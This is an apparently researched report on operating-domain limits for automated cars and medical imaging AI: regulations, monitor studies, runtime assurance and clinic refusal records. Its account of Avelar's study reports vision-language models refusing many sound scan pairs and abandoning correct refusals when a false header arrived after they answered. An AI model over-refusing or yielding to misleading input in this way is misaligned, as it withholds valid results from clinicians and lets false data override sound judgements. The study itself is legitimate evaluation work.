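An interlock can't always keep a car within its operating domain during the ten seconds. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the amended regulation allows, a car covers about 360 metres in that time. This is no problem at a motorway exit, because the map shows the end of the domain well in advance. But a bank of fog may leave the car operating outside its domain for part of that distance, so the regulation also requires makers to plan for reduced sensor range, for example by having the car slow down.

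UN Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024, covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. The maker must describe the system's limits, but the regulation concentrates on the driver. The car monitors whether the driver is engaged and issues increasingly strong warnings if not. After repeated or prolonged inattention, it must prevent the driver from using the system again until the car is restarted. For conditions the system can't detect, such as an unfamiliar road layout, the regulation relies mainly on an attentive driver.

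The newest UN rules cover automated driving in general, including cars without a driver. The UN's vehicle forum voted for them on 24 June 2026, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) called them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. They come in two forms because countries belong to two vehicle agreements. Under the older agreement, whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals, the rules are still formally a draft, Regulation 185. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, members have six months to object, and the regulation is adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. A UN official told AFP he expected it to enter into force in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

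The new rules rely less on fixed tests than Regulation 157 does. According to session reports collected by GlobalAutoRegs in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, they rely more on the maker's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use and its safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. Sidley Austin's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes this as a "safety assurance" approach, in which the maker must set out the domain by geography, road type, weather, light and traffic. The rules developed from the UN's 2024 guidelines, which recommended that a system recognise the boundaries of its domain and refuse to start outside them.

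A safety case suits a driverless taxi better than a list of fixed conditions, because no list could cover every city. But the quality of enforcement then depends on how hard the approval authority questions the maker's argument. Two authorities could reasonably disagree about whether a fog monitor that misses one dense patch in fifty is good enough. More detailed requirements may follow, since the UN working group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

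### The United States and the *Stay in Your Lane Act*

The United States voted for the UN rules too, but under the newer agreement, which doesn't oblige it to adopt them. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) notice *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, a member is expected to start its domestic process and has to explain in writing if it can't incorporate the rules (NHTSA, 2026).

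US makers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no federal standard yet covers how well an automated system must drive. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency began work on performance requirements in March 2026. By law, such a standard must be practicable and stated in objective terms, with objective test procedures. That may make it hard for NHTSA to copy UN rules that depend heavily on judging a safety case.

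In the meantime, the agency learns about many failures from mandatory crash reports. Between June and the end of 2025, it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance. These counts aren't adjusted for how far each kind of car drove, so they don't show which is safer. From June 2025 to July 2026, follow-up with the companies contributed to seven investigations and prompted seven recalls.

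NHTSA does set operating limits for one group of vehicles. A company needs an exemption to sell cars that don't meet existing standards, for example because they have no steering wheel. The agency now plans to attach an "operational authorization" to such exemptions, with terms that fit what the system can currently do. A small, low-speed service in one area could later get permission to expand. An automated car that has a steering wheel and meets the standards doesn't need this permission.

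The US Senate's *Stay in Your Lane Act* (2025) would extend enforcement to nearly all of them. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced it on 17 December 2025. Its central provision would require each maker to "ensure that the driving automation system does not operate outside" its ODD. The maker would also have to define the domain, send the definition to NHTSA and publish it word for word on its website. The bill covers any system that steers and controls speed at the same time on a sustained basis, so it includes driver assistance.

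This would change little for some makers. Briefly's copy of The Verge's report, *Tesla would have to rein in FSD under new Democratic bill*, quotes Markey's office as saying that most driver assistance systems, such as GM's Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, already work only on mapped roads. TechYes' copy, *Level 2 operational design domain markey bill*, describes the bill as aimed mostly at Tesla, whose Full Self-Driving (Supervised) works on almost any road.

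The *Stay in Your Lane Act* lets the maker set the domain, but defines it as the conditions under which the system is designed to function "safely", meaning that it poses no more than an inconsequential risk. A company could declare that its domain is every public road in the country, and its existing software would then never leave it, but the company would have to defend that declaration after each serious crash. The bill also treats the duty as a motor vehicle safety standard, so a violation could lead to a recall as well as a fine.

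A harder problem is that the duty is absolute. Software can check a car's location against a map almost perfectly, but no monitor detects fog every time. If every missed patch of fog is a violation, a careful maker has a reason to define its domain by map, speed and time of day and leave out fog. The published domain would then be easy to enforce but less informative. Requiring makers to meet a stated detection rate for sensed conditions would avoid this, but someone would have to set the rate and test whether systems meet it.

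The Stay in Your Lane Act was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026 (PolicySoup, *Stay in Your Lane Act*). A competing House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would write the term ODD into federal law but covers only SAE levels 3 to 5, which excludes driver assistance (Sidley Austin, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). A House panel advanced it in February, and Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that it would override state laws on autonomous vehicles, some of which have required that cars be unable to drive themselves outside set limits. California's 2018 rules, for example, had makers certify that a driverless car could not operate autonomously outside its disclosed area. By June, the House committee had passed a wider vehicle bill without any major provisions on autonomous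 vehicles (Holland & Knight, 2026).

### Disclosure alone or mandatory blocks

People who favour disclosure in medicine emphasise doctors' professional judgement. A doctor knows things about a patient that the maker didn't, and off-label use sometimes gives patients a treatment or test they would otherwise go without. The retinal screening study in Thailand shows how a block could do harm, because the AI was more sensitive than the local human graders on gradable images from every group of cameras. If the maker had tested only one type of camera and blocked the rest, patients photographed with the others would have been left with the less sensitive human graders.

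The same block would probably have helped in the Swiss mammography programme, where the AI missed more cancers on Philips machines than the radiologists did. In both cases the rule would be to refuse images from untested devices. Whether that helps depends on how well the system works on the untested device and how good the alternative is. The maker may not know either when it writes the rule.

Blocks can also become outdated as equipment changes. A list of permitted software versions that the maker updates once a year would lock out hospitals whose only change was a routine upgrade, including some that had tested the new version themselves. No block can act directly on a hidden condition such as local prevalence. A legal requirement for blocks could also lead makers to concentrate on the conditions that software can check, and users to assume that any system that switches on is suitable.

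The case for blocks is that disclosure works only if the right person has the information and acts on it. The counts of FDA summaries suggest that the information is often not public. Even a complete manual would not have helped the Grampian radiologists much, because upgrades to the mammography machines, not to the AI, changed the AI's scores. Respect for professional judgement is a strong argument against blocks when a doctor has weighed the risk for a particular patient, but it is much weaker when nobody knew there was a decision to make.

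It is even weaker on the road. A driver who uses a motorway system on a residential street has no special training in its limits, and the pedestrians there haven't agreed to the risk. The US National Transportation Safety Board has for years recommended limiting such systems to the conditions they were designed for. A map check is a more reliable safeguard than driver supervision, which is the principle behind Regulation 171 and the common reply to this recommendation. The mapped systems from GM and Ford show that makers can add the check and still offer the product.

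A block does little to enforce a limit if users can easily bypass it. Lin and colleagues list a recall of a device whose operator could bypass a safety interlock after it had detected smoke. If a busy radiologist could dismiss an AI block with a click, it would only be a warning.

The two positions are closest to agreement on recorded conditions. A maker could block its mammography software on any combination of scanner and software version that nobody has tested, and unlock it when the hospital submits a satisfactory local result. Radiologists couldn't override the block, but the hospital could still decide to use the system on an unlisted machine after checking that it works there. Small hospitals would have to rely on results from other hospitals with the same equipment, so each maker's list of tested combinations would have to show who tested what, on which machine, and how many cancers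 the test included.

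## Laboratory tests of software that checks operating limits

A check that blocks untested combinations of scanner and software version can be no more reliable than the records it uses to identify them. Laboratory tests show how often such records are wrong, and how well software can estimate conditions such as fog or blur from sensor data. The monitors tested usually catch large violations of the operating limits, but they also reject many inputs that the system would have handled correctly.

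### Reading the file header

When an image arrives, a header check reads the imaging machine's manufacturer, model and software version from the DICOM header. Hospitals may record the same machine under slightly different names, so the check converts the entries to a standard form before looking for the combination on the AI maker's list. It passes the image to the AI only if the combination is listed.

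The maker also has to decide whether the software should accept an image when a field is empty. Refusing the image will block some permitted machines, while accepting it will let through any machine that leaves the field blank.

Neither choice works well when a field is often missing or wrong. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* reports that one header field gave the projection (whether the X-ray shows the chest from the front or the side) for only 12,580 of 22,274 images. Relying on that field would have mislabelled 364 side views as frontal. If a product accepted only frontal views and applied a strict rule to this field, it would have refused the 9,694 images with no recorded projection and still accepted the 364 mislabelled side views.

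Other archives have similar problems. Li (2025), in *Systematic Detection and Correction of DICOM Label*, found 46,512 side views labeled as frontal among about 2.5 million images, or 1.87%. In the hospital archive used in *Building RadiologyNET*, the body-part field was empty in 59.4% of cases, although the developers could infer many of the missing values from other fields.

Some of these errors come from ordinary clinical work. According to *Large-Scale Integration of DICOM Metadata into HL7-FHIR for Medical Research*, staff often select a preset examination protocol that implies a particular body part. If they choose one meant for a different body part because it suits the patient's anatomy, the header can list the wrong part.

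The header fields for a scanner's model and software version are probably more reliable than those for projection and body part, because the model and version don't depend on the protocol and the machine normally records them itself. However, the UK mammography audit found gaps in headers too.

### Comparing the header with the image

Software can catch some header errors by checking whether the header fits the image. *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (2026) describes a model, MR-CLIP, that turns an MRI scan into one list of numbers and its header into another. The lists should be similar if the scan and header match, so low similarity suggests an error.

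The developers tested this by corrupting the headers of scans that the model had not seen. For large errors, its detection scores ranged from 0.976 to 0.997, where 1 is perfect. Subtle errors were harder to detect, and an outdated software version in an otherwise correct header might well be one of them.

An image-quality classifier checks the image itself for faults and does not use the header. Developers usually collect images that experts have marked as usable or unusable, train a network to reproduce those judgements, and choose a score below which the system rejects an image. A newer option is to describe the fault in words to a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text.

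In *Same Evidence, Different Verdicts*, Avelar (2026) tested nine vision-language models on a task with exact answers. Doctors measure the growth of lung nodules by comparing CT scans, which are stacks of X-ray slices, and missing slices can distort the measurement. Avelar took 60 matching pairs of scans and made three defective versions of each by removing slices, then asked the models which pairs to refuse.

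Four of the models missed at most 8% of the defects when they saw only the images. Two others missed at least 96%, and two more refused nearly every sound pair. Models that detected defects well could still be too strict. In the view that lined up both scans on a shared scale, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 55% of the sound pairs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused 33% and Nemotron refused 17%.

A simple rule did much better. It compared the extent and brightness of the two images row by row, and rejected the pair if they differed by more than 3%. It missed one of 360 artificial defects and none of 48 views of real mismatches. Ordinary code seems a better choice than a vision-language model for faults it can measure.

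Avelar also gave the models a header that falsely reported the defective pairs as complete. Haiku reversed 2% of its correct refusals when the header came with the images, and 91% when it came after Haiku had answered. Nemotron's figures were 43% and 100%. A neutral request to confirm the decision reversed none of 1,072 correct refusals, so being asked twice did not by itself cause the reversals.

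Adding a sentence telling the models to trust the image over the header cut these later reversals to at most 9%. A maker could also withhold the header from the model and use ordinary code to compare it with the model's answer. The experiment was limited because each model saw only one cross-section per scan and Avelar wrote the header as a one-line summary. Still, a hospital's software could easily deliver information in the same order.

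### Limits on place, speed and weather

A car can check its location much as a hospital checks a header. The satellite receiver supplies a position, the software matches it to a road on a stored map, and the map shows whether the system may run there. This is nearly as simple as checking the speed, but the map can be out of date, and a position error of a few metres can lead the software to match the car to the wrong one of two parallel roads.

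Software can check a weather limit only if the limit is stated in numbers and an instrument can measure it. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) sets out limits for a valet-parking system, which parks the car after the driver gets out. It divides fog into five grades by visibility, from more than 1,610 metres to less than 60, and rain into three grades by centimetres per hour. Light, snow and speed have similar scales. While the car is moving, the software compares current measurements with these limits.

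Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also refine the limits using simulated drives. They use a decision tree, a method that learns yes-or-no rules from examples, to find the combinations of conditions in which the car stayed safe. Two rules in their published example conflict, so an engineer needs to review the rules before anyone relies on them. Under one rule, a car travelling faster than about 44 km/h is outside the limits. Under the other, with the same light, fog and sun angle, a car travelling faster than about 57 km/h is inside the limits if rain stays below a set level. In those conditions, a car travelling at 60 km/h in light rain is outside the limits under the first rule and inside them under the second.

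### Naming road conditions from camera images

Few cars have a sensor for every condition covered by their operating limits, and training a separate detector for each condition takes a lot of work. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general vision-language models could instead identify the conditions in ordinary photographs.

The team collected ten photographs for each of 232 conditions, including types of rain, road markings and signs. Given only the full list of conditions, GPT-4o labelled 40% of the photographs correctly. The best method divided the list among five prompts, such as one for weather and one for signs, and told the model to reason step by step. This raised the figure to 73%, but it used about 24,500 tokens (word fragments) of instructions per photograph and sent the image five times. Asking the model to check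 its own answers reduced the figure to 36%.

The table gives each model's recall with the best method. Recall is the share of photographs for which the model's answer included the correct condition. "Triggers" are conditions likely to cause trouble, such as a sign that is hard to read.

| Model | Overall | Weather | Markings | Signs | Scenery | Triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 69% | 72% | 72% | 75% | 72% |
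| GPT-4o | 72% | 72% | 68% | 74% | 74% | 69% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67% | 77% | 62% | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Molmo-72B | 45% | 32% | 46% | 57% | 51% | 26% |

The weather column covers only 120 photographs, so its differences are less meaningful than they look. Llama 4 Maverick leads GPT-4o by about six images.

Ünal and colleagues conclude that 73% is too low for a monitor on board a car. Their test was probably easier than real driving, because they chose photographs that showed each condition clearly, mostly in daylight. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. A car also takes many images of the same fog, but these help only to a limited extent, because a model that misses the fog in one frame will often miss it in the next.

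On a separate collection of street photographs with broader categories, Gemini found 98% of the labelled objects, but only 71% of its detections were correct. GPT-4o found 92%, and 82% of its detections were correct. Ünal and colleagues prefer GPT-4o's balance because a false alarm can make a car stop or hand over control unnecessarily, which is dangerous in dense traffic. They think the models are already useful for checking a route before any car drives it, when a person can review the answers.

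### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

A monitor that checks for specified conditions can miss problems nobody anticipated. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection can catch some of these problems, although in theory no detector can recognise every kind of unfamiliar input.

The simplest score uses the model's own confidence. A classifier gives every class a raw score, and a function called softmax converts these scores into percentages that add up to 100. The monitor refuses the input if the highest percentage is below a threshold. If the threshold is 70%, an image that the model rates as 55% truck and 45% car gets no result. This takes almost no extra computation, but a network can give a very high percentage to the wrong class.

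Other scores use the network's internal features, the numbers it calculates on the way to an answer. The developer records these for the training images, then measures how far a new image lies from the typical values. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

D(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

Here z is the list of features for the new image, μ is their average over the training images, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The formula in effect divides by Σ, so deviations that were rare in training count for more.

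Suppose a monitor uses only two features, brightness and contrast, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is 0.9, so bright training images nearly always had high contrast. An image 2 units above average on both features has a distance of about 2.1. An image 2 units above average in brightness and 2 units below in contrast has a distance of about 8.9. Both images are the same straight-line distance from the average, but the second combination hardly ever occurred in training. A threshold of 4 would accept the first image and refuse the second.

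More elaborate scores don't reliably do better than softmax confidence. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison by Averly and Chao in which no score was best on every dataset or model, but softmax confidence did best overall.

### Envelopes derived from data

The same distance appears in the method that Christensen and colleagues propose for building an envelope from recorded data. Each recorded state, such as a combination of altitude and speed, becomes an anchor point. A new state x has an affinity to each anchor i that falls with its distance Dᵢ from that anchor:

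αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Dᵢ(x)²)

The affinity is 1 at the anchor, about 0.61 at a distance of 1, and 0.01 at a distance of 3. The method then combines the affinities to all the anchors:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x))

A state at a distance of 1 from two anchors and far from all others has a combined affinity of about 0.85. The state is inside the envelope if its affinity reaches a threshold, which the developer sets using recorded states set aside for this purpose. Because the affinity falls gradually, a system could also warn its operators before it leaves the envelope.

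Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one that advises pilots to climb or descend and one that advises them to turn. They knew the true envelopes, so they could check the results. They set the threshold to exclude at most 10% of new states similar to the recorded ones.

More than 99% of the states that the method accepted were inside the true envelope. But it accepted only 59% of the permitted test states for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one. The recorded data did not cover large parts of the true envelope, while the test drew states from all of it. On an aircraft, this monitor would give few wrong permissions but many unnecessary refusals when the aircraft flew in unusual ways.

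An older approach draws the tightest shape without dents or holes around all the recorded points. When the team left a region of states out of the vertical system's data, this shape accepted 54.7% of test states from that region. The new method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% after the developers added examples from that region, marked as forbidden.

A data-derived envelope shows the conditions in which the system has operated, which aren't necessarily safe. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the envelope includes any dangerous conditions in the recorded data. They also didn't test what happens when conditions change between development and use, as would happen at a new site.

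### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that these methods often target the wrong thing. A monitor is meant to stop wrong answers, but a model can be right about unfamiliar inputs and wrong about familiar ones. They propose judging a monitor by how well it rejects the model's errors, a task they call out-of-model-scope detection.

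They illustrate the problem with small photographs of ten kinds of objects, which they made progressively brighter.

| Brightness | Share classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Original | 93.7% |
| Factor of 2 | 80.4% |
| Factor of 3 | 55.2% |
| Factor of 4 | 37.9% |

It isn't clear where "unfamiliar" should begin in this table. Suppose a monitor receives 10,000 original photographs and 10,000 at twice the brightness, and it accepts all the originals and rejects all the bright ones. It would get a perfect score on a test of OOD detection. It would stop 1,960 wrong answers, but it would also discard 8,040 right ones and let through 630 wrong answers on the originals.

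Guérin and colleagues tested six monitors on two networks and 27 sets of unfamiliar images, including new kinds of objects, blurred or brightened pictures, and images deliberately altered to fool the network. They found that excellent results on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection can give a false impression of safety, and that the monitor with the best OOD score isn't necessarily the best at catching the network's errors. Monitors improved when developers built them using only training images that the network had classified correctly.

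Their objection applies most strongly when conditions change but the right answer is still one of the model's options, as with a slightly brighter photograph or a foggier road. It is weaker for completely new objects. A model that can answer only "cat" or "dog" can't be right about a frog, so rejecting an image of a frog doesn't discard a correct answer.

Refusing some inputs that the model would get right can still be sensible. If a maker has never tested its system in heavy fog, it has no evidence that the system will stay accurate there. Refusing those inputs is a sensible precaution, but the maker should count the correct answers lost. Judging a monitor by the errors it stops also requires labelled data, which a new site may not have, and the test must be repeated when the model changes.

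### Three monitors on a landing system

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of monitor on the same task, in which a small neural network had to find the runway in images of an aircraft's approach. The team trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images and tested it on 2,212 others showing different runways.

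Each image passed through the monitors in turn:

- The domain monitor used the aircraft's position and angle. It refused an image if the aircraft was outside a defined approach path, for example more than 3 nautical miles from the runway or rolled by more than 10 degrees.
- The unfamiliar-input monitor measured four properties of the image, including brightness and the number of edges. It refused an image if any of the four was extreme compared with the training images.
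- The output monitor examined values from the network's last layer before its answer. It refused a detection if these values fell outside the ranges seen when the network had been right.

The network made an error on 20.2% of the test images. The table gives shares of all the images, except in the last column, which is calculated from the other figures.

| Monitor | Errors stopped | Errors missed | Correct results refused | Alarms that stopped an error |
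|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Model output | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, because all three together stopped about half the errors and no single one stopped even a quarter. But a monitor that refused images at random would stop an error in about 20% of its alarms, and the domain and unfamiliar-input monitors did hardly better than that on these images. The domain monitor is still useful for enforcing a limit that the designers chose, but that limit was not a good guide to where this network failed.

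The team then added fog, blur, noise or extra brightness to the test images. They didn't use the domain monitor, because it checks an aircraft's recorded position, which fog doesn't change. This table shows some of the results, again as shares of all images.

| Damage | Images with an error | Unfamiliar-input monitor: errors stopped | Unfamiliar-input monitor: correct results refused | Output monitor: errors stopped | Output monitor: correct results refused |
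|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Severe defocus blur | 61.6% | 61.6% | 38.4% | 13.0% | 15.4% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| Severe noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

The ranking reversed on damaged images. The output monitor, which had given the fewest false alarms on ordinary images, missed most of the errors, probably because the damage also disturbed the values it relied on. The unfamiliar-input monitor stopped nearly all the errors in severe fog, but only by rejecting 95% of the images, including most of those the network had read correctly. It also missed most of the errors caused by medium frosted blur.

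Dario and colleagues accept a high refusal rate for damaged images because they expect such damage to be rare. That argument is less convincing for an airport with regular fog. They conclude that these monitors currently refuse too many good images to be used in a safety-critical system. Their unfamiliar-input monitor was deliberately simple, so a better one might refuse fewer of them.

### Why most alarms can be false

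Most of a monitor's alarms can be false if inputs outside the operating limits are rare, just as most flags in breast screening are false because few of the people screened have cancer. Suppose 1% of inputs lie outside the limits, and a monitor catches 95% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the inputs inside. About 84% of its alarms would then be false.

| Out of 10,000 inputs | Alarm | No alarm |
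|---|---|---|
| Outside the envelope (100) | 95 | 5 |
| Inside the envelope (9,900) | 495 | 9,405 |

Of the monitor's 590 alarms, 95 (about 16%) are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1%. But if 20% of the inputs lay outside the envelope, as they might during a week of fog, about 83% of the alarms would be correct even with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

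Even a correct alarm doesn't always prevent an error. Suppose the system is as accurate as in the brightness experiment, with 93.7% accuracy on inputs inside the envelope and 80.4% on those outside, and that the monitor's false alarms are unrelated to the system's errors. Only about 50 of the 590 alarms would stop a wrong answer. Nearly 600 wrong answers would get through, almost all of them on inputs inside the envelope.

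At a 5% false-alarm rate, a car camera that takes ten images a second would produce a false alarm about every two seconds. Designers can require several alarms in a row before the car reacts, which filters out brief false alarms. However, consecutive images are very similar, so false alarms tend to come in runs, and waiting for more images uses up time the car may need to stop.

### What happens after an alarm

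The system can respond by refusing to give a result, by handing the task to a person, or by switching to something simpler.

Refusal works well for stored images because they can wait until staff correct the header or a radiologist reads them without the AI. A false alarm mainly causes extra work or delay. The software must show clearly that the AI hasn't read the image, because a blank result could look like a negative one. A triage tool must also leave any scan it refuses in the normal queue.

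A moving car can't wait, and a driverless car has nobody to take control, so its designers need an automatic response that works in whatever situation caused the alarm.

Aviation engineers have a general design for this, called runtime assurance. ASTM International's standard F3269 describes it for aircraft with functions too complex to verify fully by conventional methods. The complex function, such as a neural network, normally controls the aircraft. A separate monitor checks whether the aircraft is approaching a safety limit. If it is, a switch gives control to a simpler recovery function, which might level the wings or make the aircraft climb. Engineers can concentrate their strictest checks on the monitor, the switch and the recovery function.

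The switch has to happen while recovery is still possible. A car at 100 km/h that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 64 metres to stop. If the monitor takes half a second to respond, the car travels another 14 metres first, for a total of 78. In fog that limits visibility to 60 metres, an alarm triggered by a visible obstacle comes too late. The monitor has to respond to the fog and slow the car before an obstacle comes into view.

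Runtime assurance works best when the monitor can measure the danger without relying on the AI. An altimeter can show that an aircraft is too low, whatever the neural network outputs. Perception is harder to monitor because, as Dario and colleagues point out, complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to neural networks.

The valet-parking system shows how this can weaken a fallback. The car makes an emergency stop when its neural-network object detector finds an obstacle within a critical distance. If fog hides a pedestrian from the detector, the car won't make the emergency stop. A separate sensor, such as radar, could also trigger the brake, but the designers would then have to show that fog, rain or dirt is unlikely to make both sensors miss an obstacle at once.

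Operators can avoid some of these emergencies through planning. Ünal and colleagues note that a system's network should exclude roads whose conditions exceed the system's abilities. That works for tunnels and roads without markings, because a map can record them. Sudden fog on a permitted road still requires a monitor and a fallback that work while the car is moving.

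## Clinic records of devices that refuse unsuitable images

Eye clinics that screen for diabetic retinopathy have used AI systems that refuse poor photographs since at least 2018. Several clinics have published how often the systems refused photographs and what that meant for patients. A radiologist will usually read a mammogram that an AI system refuses, but screening clinics often have nobody who can read a retinal photograph, so the patient needs another photograph or has to travel to a specialist.

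### What IDx-DR's software checks

IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, gives a result without a doctor reading the photographs. The FDA (2018) authorised it to detect more than mild retinopathy in adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy. The authorisation covers one camera, the Topcon NW400.

The FDA's summary of the decision, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018) reproduces, shows that the maker handles the system's limits in different ways:

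| Limit | How the maker handles it |
|---|---|
| Two photographs of each eye, centred on different parts of the retina | Software check |
| Adequate image quality | Software check |
| Topcon NW400 camera | Warning on the label |
| Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy | Statement on the label |
| An operator who can take good photographs | Four-hour training course |

The quality check is an interlock, and after refusing an image the software advises the operator how to take a better one. The camera model is recorded, so that limit should be easier to enforce, but the summary describes no check for it. According to Innolitics (2021), a later version requires a 45-degree field of view and an image at least 1,000 pixels across, and other cameras can meet these requirements. The maker's current label, in Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use*, simply instructs users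 not to submit photographs from other cameras.

The FDA based its decision on a trial that enrolled 900 patients at ten primary-care sites. None of the operators had photographed an eye before. IDx-DR gave a result for 819 of the 852 patients whose eyes expert graders could also assess, or 96.1%. (Another passage in the summary counts 38 refusals instead of 33, which would make the share 95.6%.)

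Reaching that figure took repeated attempts. About 65% of patients had usable photographs at the first attempt, and another 12% after one or two retries. The other 23.6% needed at least three retries, and the same share needed drops to dilate (widen) their pupils. Without the drops, the system would probably have read photographs from only about three-quarters of the patients.

Ten of the 38 refused patients had more than mild retinopathy, a similar proportion to the rest. The trial's reported sensitivity of 87.4% (173 of 198 patients) excludes those ten. Counting them as missed cases lowers the sensitivity to 83.2%. The label's instructions are therefore to retest a refused patient immediately or refer them to an eye specialist. The label also includes a warning that a patient whose images the system can't read even after dilation may have a cataract or retinopathy that threatens their sight.

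### Refusals in Thai clinics

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that were using a retinal system from Google. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients with diabetes. Nurses normally sent photographs to a specialist elsewhere and could wait up to ten weeks for an answer, while Google's system could in principle give one in less than ten minutes.

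The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, MIT Technology Review's report on the study. Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject anything below a certain quality to protect its accuracy. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

Patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they saw no sign of disease in a rejected photograph and thought the trip unnecessary. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing photographs to get them accepted.

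Slow internet connections caused further delays because the system had to upload each image for processing. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in its first two hours.

Google's team considered training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases and adjusting the model to cope with imperfect images. In a later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, regional specialists checked every image as a safeguard. Of its 7,651 patients, 31.5% were referred for disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight, so the figure doesn't show how many referrals were due to image quality alone.

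### Strict and lenient checks in India

Google's ARDA system has also screened more than 600,000 patients in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 4,537 of these patients from 45 sites and had US ophthalmologists grade one photograph per patient.

ARDA classified 947 of the photographs (20.9%) as ungradable for retinopathy, while the ophthalmologists classified 596 (13.1%) as ungradable. ARDA therefore refused at least 351 photographs that the ophthalmologists could grade. It detected moderate or worse retinopathy in 674 photographs. The clinics referred patients with either result, so poor images may well have caused more referrals than visible retinopathy did.

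Brant and colleagues explain that the quality check was deliberately strict, to give the disease model better images, and that each institution could in principle choose a different setting. On the images that passed, ARDA had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe or more advanced retinopathy.

Older patients were refused more often, with 32.5% of those over 60 having an ungradable photograph, compared with 14.9% of younger patients. Brant and colleagues suggest that cloudy lenses and pupils that don't dilate fully may be the reason. About 38% of the patients came from rural sites, but the article doesn't compare their refusal rate with that of urban patients.

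The sample includes only photographs on which all three graders reached a consensus, so it may have excluded some of borderline quality. Staff could take up to three photographs of each eye and then use drops, so the share of patients who left without a result may have been lower than 20.9%.

A system with a much more lenient check had the opposite problem and accepted too many unsuitable images. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues compared three commercial systems and installed the best one at a community health centre in Punjab (*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, 2025). It accepted 682 of 686 eyes and gave an answer for 46 of the 50 that human graders called ungradable.

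Nobody knows how many of those 46 answers were wrong, because the graders couldn't read the photographs. But 21 of the 50 ungradable eyes had cataracts, and the system refused none of the photographs of those eyes. A refusal might have sent these patients to an eye doctor who could treat the cataract.

In gradable eyes, the system caught 78.9% of the cases serious enough to refer, with a specificity of 98.1%. The article also reports a sensitivity of 99.6% for retinopathy of any severity, but this can't be right, because the system found retinopathy in 124 eyes and the graders found it in 189. Sensitivity and specificity appear to be swapped in the table, which would make the true sensitivity 64.7%.

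### Counting the refused patients

A German study shows how much a system's apparent accuracy depends on how patients with refused images are counted. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, tested IDx-DR and another product, RetCAD, on 1,716 patients at a specialised diabetes centre. Staff took the photographs without dilating the pupils. Ophthalmologists then examined every patient through dilated pupils, and their diagnosis served as the reference standard.

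IDx-DR gave no result for a third of the patients. Staff couldn't obtain the required photographs from 7.8%, and the software refused those of another 25.5%. An ophthalmologist could grade the photographs of 1,217 patients and IDx-DR could grade those of 1,145, so the software's check wasn't unusually strict. The main problem was probably that the patients' pupils weren't dilated. This fits the American trial, where almost a quarter of patients needed dilating drops.

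The published percentages imply these counts for IDx-DR:

| | Flagged | Cleared | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy (313 patients) | 165 | 18 | 130 |
| Mild or no retinopathy (1,403 patients) | 164 | 798 | 441 |

**The same results give three different answers to the question of how many sick patients the system catches:**

- Among patients with a result, it flagged 165 of 183, or 90%.
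- Among all patients, it flagged 165 of 313, or 53%.
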